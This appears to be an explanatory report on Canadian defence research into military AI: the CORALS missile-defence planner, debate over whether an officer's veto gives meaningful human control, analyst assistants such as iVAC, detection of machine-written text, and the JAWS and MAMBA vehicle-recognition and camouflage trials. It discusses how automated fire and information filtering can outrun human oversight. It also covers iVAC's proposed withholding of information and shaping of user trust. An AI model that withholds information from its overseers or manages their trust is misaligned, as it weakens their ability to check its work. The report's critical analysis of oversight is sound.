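CORALS first plans for each target as if it were the only one, timing each action for its highest chance of success. It then merges these plans and looks for conflicts, such as two actions that need the same radar, or a weapon pointing into its blind zone. To remove a conflict, it reschedules an action or, if that does not work, deletes one. Each change produces a new plan, so the program searches a branching set of possible repairs. It keeps the best conflict-free plan found so far.

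An invented example with two missiles, X and Y, shows the procedure. The ship can fire one radar-guided shot at each missile, with a success probability of 0.8 at the best moment. It can also use one backup defence against each, which needs no radar and has a success probability of 0.5. If these succeed or fail independently, the ship defeats each missile with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But only one radar is free, and the shot at X needs it from second 20 to second 30, while the shot at Y needs it from second 25 to second 35.

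Suppose that firing at Y five seconds later lowers that shot's chance to 0.6, and that firing at X five seconds earlier lowers that shot's chance to 0.7. Suppose also that the threat score is 9 for X and 3 for Y. The possible repairs then compare as follows:

| Repair | X defeated | Y defeated | Both defeated | Expected threat survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at Y later | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
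| Fire at X earlier | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.765 | 1.65 |
| Cancel the guided shot at Y | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.40 |

The last two columns correspond to the two measures of plan quality that CORALS offered. One is the probability that the ship survives, which equals the "both defeated" column if either missile would sink it. On this measure, the best repair is to fire at X earlier. The other measure multiplies each target's threat level by the probability that every action against it fails, then adds up the results. A lower total is better, so on this measure the best repair is to fire at Y later, which protects the shot at the more threatening missile.

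The operator chooses the measure, so people influence the plan before CORALS starts calculating. Threat scores also affect the plan. If an officer judged X and Y equally dangerous and gave both a 6, the second measure would also favour firing at X earlier. Neither measure includes weapon cost or partial damage to the ship, which Benaskeur and colleagues left as possible extensions.

The operator also sets a maximum planning time. If time runs out, CORALS returns the best plan it has found, which may not be the best possible one. In the example, a program that had tried only the later shot at Y would return a plan with a 0.72 chance of defeating both missiles and miss the better one. However, a longer limit can leave an officer less time to examine the result.

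Once the calculation had started, the operator had less influence. In 2011, Benaskeur and colleagues were still investigating mixed initiative, in which an officer could suggest alternatives or force the program to include a particular step. They were also extending CORALS from one ship to several. They reported that the program had proved efficient in experiments, but they supported it mainly by comparing its features with those of other planners. They reported no comparison of crews working with and without CORALS.

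### The 2020 trial

DRDC Toronto later used CORALS to study how a crew should work with such automation. In *Naval operations room director team structure for employing advanced threat evaluation*, Ho (2020) reported on simulated missions with four teams, each made up of an operations room officer and a subordinate sensor weapons controller.

The trial compared two ways of organising the pair. In the traditional structure, the controller handled both threat evaluation and weapons, and the officer approved the controller's actions. In the "functional" structure, the officer evaluated threats and the controller dealt only with weapons. The trial also compared two levels of automation, which correspond to Chalmers's two protocols. At the lower level, the software only recommended actions, and at the higher level it carried them out unless the operators intervened.

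Ho found no strong benefit from the functional structure, but the results suggested that more automation helped. The abstract does not specify whether this benefit was in speed, accuracy or workload. Ho also warned that the navy would have to address trust in the automation if it adopted more advanced TEWA software.

Four teams are too few to show much. If every team worked at both levels of automation and automation made no difference, all four would still do better at the higher level by chance once in 16 trials. One unusually skilled or suspicious pair could also change the overall result considerably. Running more missions with the same teams would give a better picture of those eight people, but little information about how other crews differ from them. The finding about team structure is also hard to interpret, because a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit.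 The result is best treated as a reason for a larger trial.

### Whether a veto is enough

If letting the software act improves a ship's defence, the navy must also decide whether a veto gives people enough control. Much of the debate on autonomous weapons uses the term "meaningful human control". A NATO report found broad agreement that armed forces will need it, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. There is less agreement on what it requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that the term's ambiguity can help bring governments' positions closer together. The term also moves the discussion from defining autonomy to deciding what kinds and levels of control people ought to have.

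A few months after Ho's report, Irandoust and Benaskeur (2020), two of the scientists behind CORALS, took up the question in *Human-Autonomy Teaming for Critical Command and Control Functions*. They proposed dividing threat evaluation and response planning between people and automation according to the strengths of each, and argued that this design conforms to the principles of meaningful human control. However, they had helped to develop the approach to automation they were assessing.

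Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) argue for a more demanding test, under which control is meaningful only if people have enough cognitive resources to exercise it and the system's behaviour is sufficiently predictable in the setting where they use it.

Canada's official position instead uses the term "appropriate human involvement", which covers both human judgment and human control. *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the government's 2024 submission to the United Nations, opposes fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would make responsibility for decisions hard to trace. It holds commanders accountable for all uses of force under their command, whether by a subordinate or a machine. It also calls for unpredictability to be "sufficiently low". It does not specify whether a person must approve each shot, and it asks governments to work towards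 a common understanding of what involvement the law requires.

The difference between approval and veto matters most when an officer doesn't have time to check every target. Suppose the system is set to fire at five targets within 20 seconds, and the officer needs eight seconds to check each one, which leaves time for only two. If the system must wait for approval, it does not fire at the other three, and a missile may hit the ship. If it fires unless the officer vetoes, it fires at all three, one of which may be an airliner.

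A veto can arguably still meet both standards. Officers exercise control before the attack, when they choose the mode, correct threat scores and select the measure of plan quality. They could also restrict automatic fire to conditions approved in advance, as Chalmers suggested, such as fast, low objects heading for the ship. Tsamados et al. (2024) support a broader view of control, in which it comes from people and machines working together rather than from human supervision alone. Canada's emphasis on the commander's accountability is also compatible with this view. Requiring approval guarantees little under time pressure, because an officer who approves all five shots without checking them understands the targets no better than one who lets the software proceed.

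Whether the target carries people also matters. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised a stricter requirement for military teams of people and machines, under which people must make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety and physical integrity. An incoming missile has nobody on board, and shooting it down may save the ship's crew. Firing at an aircraft with people on board is a much clearer case of a moral decision. If the officer's veto expires after a few seconds, the software makes that decision whenever the officer is busy.

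The main objection is that a ship needs this automation most in a large, simultaneous attack, when its officers have the least capacity to supervise it. That is hard to reconcile with van Diggelen and colleagues' first condition. The out-of-the-loop problem makes it worse, because an officer who has been watching the software work may not understand the situation well enough to see that one of its decisions is wrong. Officers who trust the system too much will not use the veto, and those who trust it too little will spend their few seconds rechecking sound decisions. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody describe this effect of distrust in their work on teams of people and machines.

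CORALS is also less predictable than its explicit rules suggest, because its plan can depend on how far the search has got when time runs out. More seriously, if an object is misidentified, the plan can satisfy every constraint and still direct fire at the wrong object. The officer would have to notice the error in the track, because the plan itself might not look wrong.

A veto alone probably fails van Diggelen and colleagues' test in a large attack. It is more likely to pass if officers have limited automatic fire in advance to objects that are very unlikely to have people on board, and if they have time to check the doubtful ones. Canada's standard is easier to meet because it leaves "appropriate" undefined, although its reference to human judgment is hard to reconcile with a shot that nobody has considered. Researchers could test this by including misidentified airliners in simulated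 attacks and counting how often officers veto the shot in time.

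## Tools for intelligence analysts and surveillance operators, from 2014 to 2026

Intelligence analysts usually have more time than a ship's crew under missile attack, but they have far more material to review. Since 2014, Valcartier has worked on software that finds documents for them, draws inferences about an adversary, and picks out suspicious text or military vehicles. If the software flags something wrong or unimportant, a person can still reject it, but a miss is harder to correct because nobody sees the report or image that the software failed to flag.

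### The virtual analyst

In 2014, Valcartier published a plan for the Intelligence Virtual Analyst Capability (iVAC), a software assistant for the military's intelligence analysts. *Intelligence virtual analyst capability* (Bergeron-Guyard, Lavigne and colleagues, 2014) described two kinds of overload that iVAC should relieve. Data overload comes from sources such as long video recordings and social media, where only a tiny fraction of the material may be useful. Cognitive overload comes from having to work out what the pieces mean together, often in very little time.

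The plan was part of a wider vision with three components. The analysts, called "neurons", would "remain in charge" and make all major decisions. "Smart bits" were small, tested programs that could work in sequence, and "smart pixels" were the displays and other interfaces. The assistant would run the programs and present the results, so that analysts could focus on interpretation.

The proposed system would take on work in three stages. It would first help with simple tasks and learn from watching the analyst, then carry out whole tasks, and eventually perhaps take over parts of an analyst's role. Its progress would depend on users' ratings of its work. Bergeron-Guyard and colleagues expected users to want to approve any increase in its autonomy.

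Even so, iVAC would do a lot without being asked. It would look for new sources on networks and in the user's email, work out what information a task required, and rate the credibility of what it found. It would also estimate the analyst's stress and fatigue, choose when to interrupt, and withhold information that seemed irrelevant. Withholding information is the hardest of these functions to supervise. The plan called for a record of the reasons and sources behind each action or recommendation, which would help an analyst check a suggestion but would be less likely to reveal an omission.

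Bergeron-Guyard and colleagues wanted users to trust the assistant highly. Ideally, it would estimate how much the user trusted it and adapt its behaviour to increase that trust, but they found no technology that could do this. They also cited research suggesting that an on-screen character can increase trust. Chalmers, in 1998, had instead wanted operators to neither overestimate nor underestimate an aid. An assistant that gains trust through its manner could encourage people to rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. The team also proposed letting users record their confidence separately for each type of task, which is closer to Chalmers's aim.

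### What the first version could do

Most of this remained a plan. *Integration framework for heterogeneous analysis components* (Bergeron-Guyard, 2014) described the software that would connect the parts and a first application built on it, a document search.

The user types a request in ordinary language. One component turns it into a command, using handwritten grammar rules and the set of words in the request. Another sends the command to the right service, such as a search engine or a database, and a third assembles the response. Developers can replace one service without rebuilding the others. The program shows how it interpreted the request, so the user can spot a misunderstanding.

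The search relies on a standard measure of how important a word is in a document. In simplified form:

importance = uses in the document × (all documents ÷ documents containing the word)

Suppose that 500 reports in a collection of 1,000 contain "vehicle" and 10 contain "culvert". In a report that uses each word four times, "vehicle" scores 4 × 2 = 8 and "culvert" scores 4 × 100 = 400. The rarer word is a much better clue to the report's subject.

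Analysts can mark a result as irrelevant, or as relevant with a request for more like it. The program then changes the weight of each search word:

new weight = old weight + average importance in relevant documents − average importance in irrelevant documents

The menu also offers "No More Like This" for a relevant document, but in this version the choice had no effect.

A slider sets how much weight the search gives the analyst's "context", which in this version means keywords and relevant documents the analyst has already saved. If the slider is at α, between 0 and 1, the context keywords get a weight of α and the words in the new request get 1 − α. At 0.8, the context counts four times as much as the new request, and at 1 the new request has no effect.

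The slider lets analysts directly control the filter, but it does not show them which documents have dropped down the list. The feedback could also reinforce confirmation bias, because analysts who mark only reports that support their theory will get more like them. A simple check would be to repeat an important search with the slider at zero and no feedback.

Bergeron-Guyard postponed a feature that would suggest documents used by people in similar roles. The report describes no trial with analysts, so it contains no evidence on how many relevant documents the search missed or whether it saved time.

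### Inferences about an adversary

Another Valcartier project dealt with "intelligence preparation of the battlefield", in which analysts study the terrain, the weather and an adversary to work out what the adversary may do. *Self-improving inference system to support the intelligence preparation of the battlefield* (Bergeron Guyard, 2014) describes interviews and a workshop with seven military specialists, which helped the team identify over 160 reasoning requirements. A survey of 27 existing tools found that they were better at describing a situation than at assessing the threat or the adversary's options. The project built two working prototypes over three years.

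The first used if-then rules. In Bergeron Guyard's fictitious example, the software has two facts: a person belongs to a local group, and the group has a pro-insurgent ideology. Under its rules, each member shares the group's ideology, and anyone with that ideology intends to act against the coalition. People may join such a group out of fear or family loyalty, so the software can wrongly infer hostile intent even when both facts are right.

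When an analyst started the reasoning, the software automatically added its conclusions to the description of the situation. An icon beside each item showed where it came from. Bergeron Guyard warned that rules that fire too often can add to the overload they are meant to relieve. The rules also cannot express degrees, so a person or vehicle either counts as a threat or does not.

For this reason, the second prototype compared the current situation with past cases. The user chooses the features to compare and weights them, as in the plan-ranking program CASAP, and the program adds up the weighted similarity scores. An invented example with two past bombings shows how this works:

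| Feature | Weight | Similarity to case 1 | Similarity to case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bomb | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Location | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Target | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Case 2 ranks first, but if the analyst moves 0.1 of the weight from location to the type of bomb, case 1 leads 0.74 to 0.62. If different groups carried out the two bombings, this small change would point to a different suspect.

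Analysts had more control over this prototype. They could inspect the comparison feature by feature, reorder the cases, and mark them as relevant or irrelevant. A learning program then adjusted the results. A conclusion entered the description of the situation only when the analyst saved it. However, the analyst also set a minimum score and a maximum number of results, so the prototype could leave out a useful case that fell just outside those limits.

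The learning program needed consistent feedback, and the comparison needed a good stock of cases. Bergeron Guyard suggested starting with a few typical cases, which would make the tool useful sooner but might steer analysts towards familiar explanations. The report, which gave no error rates, concluded that both methods had shown their value but that the prototypes still needed real data and trials with analysts.

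### Mockingbird and machine-written text

These prototypes relied largely on rules, keywords and cases that people had entered. Valcartier's more recent tools rely more on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples. Analysts also now have to detect fake news made with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. In *Contemporary Media and the AI-goldrush from a Military Perspective*, Devereaux, Lecocq and colleagues used commercial AI tools to invent news events, including a sinkhole in Ottawa, and concluded that even a trained analyst would need to cross-check sources to detect such fakes.

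Mockingbird is a prototype meant to help with that work. Zachary Devereaux and three Valcartier colleagues, including Bergeron-Guyard, described it in *National Security in the Age of AI and Robotics* (2025), a collection from the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence policy organization. Much of the article concerns work still to be done.

The tool for detecting machine-written text takes in news articles, social media posts and other public text. To train it, the team needs many examples labelled as human- or machine-written, with personal details removed. Canada's National Research Council is helping to find data and review detection methods. The next step is to extract features such as grammatical patterns, repetition and how often an account posts. A machine-learning model then uses these features to separate human text from machine text. The team plans to retrain the model regularly as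 text generators change.

Mockingbird is meant to estimate where automated text appears and whether the amount is rising or falling, which might reveal an organised deception campaign. But honest writers may also use language models, and people can write lies without them, so someone still has to check the claim and its source. The article refers to federal principles for responsible AI but does not explain who would review Mockingbird's results, or how.

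To show why the prototype was needed, the team tried six commercial detectors on a seven-paragraph essay. A language model had written all of it except two sentences.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Copyleaks | AI content in every paragraph |
| GPTZero | 72 per cent AI-generated |
| Sapling | First four paragraphs at least 99 per cent fake, last three almost 0 per cent |
| Winston AI | 99 per cent human |
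| Scribbr | 41 to 42 per cent chance of AI generation |
| ZeroGPT | Human-written |

A detection method based on a language model also picked two passages as the most likely to be human, and both picks were wrong. The detectors disagreed about this one essay, which is far too small a sample to estimate how often each one fails. The article gives no error rates for Mockingbird itself.

Those rates would matter because even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the human-written posts. It flags 450 machine-written posts and 475 human-written ones, so more than half of its warnings are wrong. An analyst who reads only the flagged posts will also miss the other 50 machine-written ones.

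DRDC has tried another tool, the Cluster Analysis and Data Exploration Toolset (CADET), on a larger set of messages. According to DRDC's *Impact Report 2025* (2025), CADET analysed over 24,000 fictitious social media messages during an exercise and detected disinformation narratives. DRDC does not name the centre responsible. Because the messages were invented, the organisers could in principle have counted the false narratives CADET missed, but the report does not include that figure.

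### Drafting public messages with language models

Valcartier has also tested language models for writing. *I need this yesterday* (Devereaux and Lteif, 2024) takes its idea from a scenario in an ethics course. In the scenario, a fictional officer, Major Hinton, asks an AI system for a briefing note on recruitment, spends an hour revising it, and sends it to her commander without mentioning that she used AI. The note later influences the unit's recruitment strategy.

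Devereaux and Lteif, who both had experience managing social media, gave similar tasks to the commercial tools JasperAI, OpenAI Playground and Bing Copilot. In 45 minutes they produced two briefing notes, a blog post, a Facebook advertisement, a post for X and a publication calendar. They also had the better briefing note translated into French. They themselves judged the results to be solid first drafts that needed review before publication.

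Devereaux and Lteif found several problems with the output. The post for X offered a signing bonus of up to $19,000 but omitted that the bonus depends on the job. The blog post used the American spelling "defense". When they asked Copilot for pictures of military equipment, it added that the lifetime cost of Canada's Cyclone helicopters would exceed $14.87 billion and that two had still not arrived, details unlikely to help a recruitment campaign. They concluded that someone who knows the subject must check the output, partly because a model's false statements can be convincing.

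Their own paper suggests that such checks are fallible. They asked a model to write a conclusion about using AI in public affairs, but it wrote about using AI to recruit people. The conclusion included a claim that this would reduce human bias, which the experiment had not examined. They printed it and did not mention the mistake in their list of problems. The paper's abstract also misspells the organisation's name as "Defense Research and Development Canada".

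The paper reports a significant increase in speed, but nobody timed the same work without AI. There were no independent reviewers, so the test cannot show how many errors an ordinary public affairs officer would miss. The time saved also depends on how long proper checking takes. Major Hinton's commander has less reason to check the note closely if unaware that software drafted it.

By April 2026, DRDC was also using AI to prepare government documents for release. Defence Stories' *The future is now at DRDC* (2026) describes Shadow Maker, a tool that helps staff black out sensitive information in files requested by the public. Errors could disclose a secret or withhold something the public has a right to see. The article does not connect the tool with Valcartier or give any test results.

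### Teaching sensors to recognise vehicles

Valcartier is developing the Joint Algorithmic Warfighter Sensor (JAWS), a set of sensors in different places linked to machine-learning models that detect, identify and track objects in images. It is meant to reduce the amount of material that soldiers have to watch.

The models need training images of the things they should recognise. Thatcher reported in *Canadian Army Today* that the team collected some at Valcartier on a snowy February day. Two armoured vehicles drove in circles and figures of eight, followed by a lighter vehicle, a snowmobile, and soldiers on snowshoes pulling a sled. Handheld thermal imagers, six infrared and daylight cameras, and about six cheap commercial cameras recorded them from the ground, while two drones filmed from above. The defence scientist Mélanie Breton said the models needed poor images as well as good ones,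 because soldiers would not always have a perfect picture.

The soldiers changed their camouflage and carried both Canadian and foreign weapons so that the team could find out whether the software could tell friend from foe. At the time, the software could barely distinguish a soldier lying down from an animal.

Soldiers who knew the equipment then drew boxes around the objects in the images and labelled them. The work was so tedious that they did it for no more than two weeks at a time. During training, the program compares its answers with these labels and adjusts itself millions of times. Valérie Lavigne, who had also worked on iVAC, warned about objects that were not in its training images: "It can extrapolate, but you won't know for sure." High accuracy on those images would therefore not show how well JAWS recognises an unfamiliar vehicle.

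The army is interested in AI for artillery targeting as well as surveillance. An artillery observer currently identifies a target from a booklet, finds its position on a paper map and passes the details to a signaller, who sends them by voice to the guns. Someone there writes them down and enters them into a computer. Major Rick Parent, who led an artillery modernisation project, saw AI as a way to remove at least one of these steps and described the data collection as a start towards automating the link from sensor to weapon. Removing manual steps could prevent copying errors, but it would also remove chances for someone to notice that a target is wrong.

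Parent also suggested that software could monitor the video from an armoured vehicle's thermal camera and sound an alert when it detected something unusual. The crew would get less tired, but if they stopped watching between alerts, they would depend on the software to detect every threat.

DRDC tried JAWS at Project Convergence Capstone 4, a multinational experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 18 February to 20 March 2024. About 60 members of the Canadian Army took part. The team had trained the models on real and computer-generated images and could continue training them in the field. JAWS marked possible objects of interest in real time, and operators could confirm them on a tactical app called ATAK. The confirmed detections went into the common operating picture, the shared display that commanders use to follow events.

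This arrangement lets an operator decide what enters the shared picture, but it does little about objects that JAWS misses. Suppose that JAWS detects 15 of 20 vehicles and mistakes five rocks for vehicles. A careful operator rejects the rocks, but the picture still lacks five vehicles, and nothing in it shows that they are missing. DRDC's account of the trial gives no figures for missed objects, false alarms or how often operators wrongly confirmed a detection.

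DRDC also demonstrated ARAMIS, an AI tool for screening video from aircraft, at the multinational event Bold Quest 25. The DRDC report on 2025 lists the demonstration but gives no results.

### Camouflage against AI: the MAMBA trial

An adversary can also try to cause misses. Canada and Australia have jointly tested camouflage against AI targeting programs, according to Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. From 2 to 12 September 2025, Valcartier hosted a larger trial called Men Against Machines (MAMBA), with scientists and military personnel from 10 NATO countries. DRDC (2025) described it as NATO's first direct test of camouflage and deception against AI in a realistic field setting.

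In a trial with more than 120 participants, soldiers from a Canadian brigade hid themselves and their vehicles during simulated operations, and drones with AI-driven sensors tried to detect and classify them. The AI was commercially available, which makes the trial relevant to adversaries without advanced programs of their own.

A trial of this kind can measure misses directly, because the organisers could record where every soldier and vehicle was. Researchers could also show the same images to trained observers to learn whether people and software overlook the same things. If they do, an operator's review of the images would add little protection. DRDC's announcement gives no detection rates and does not mention such a comparison. Some of the results may stay restricted, since an adversary could use them to choose better camouflage.
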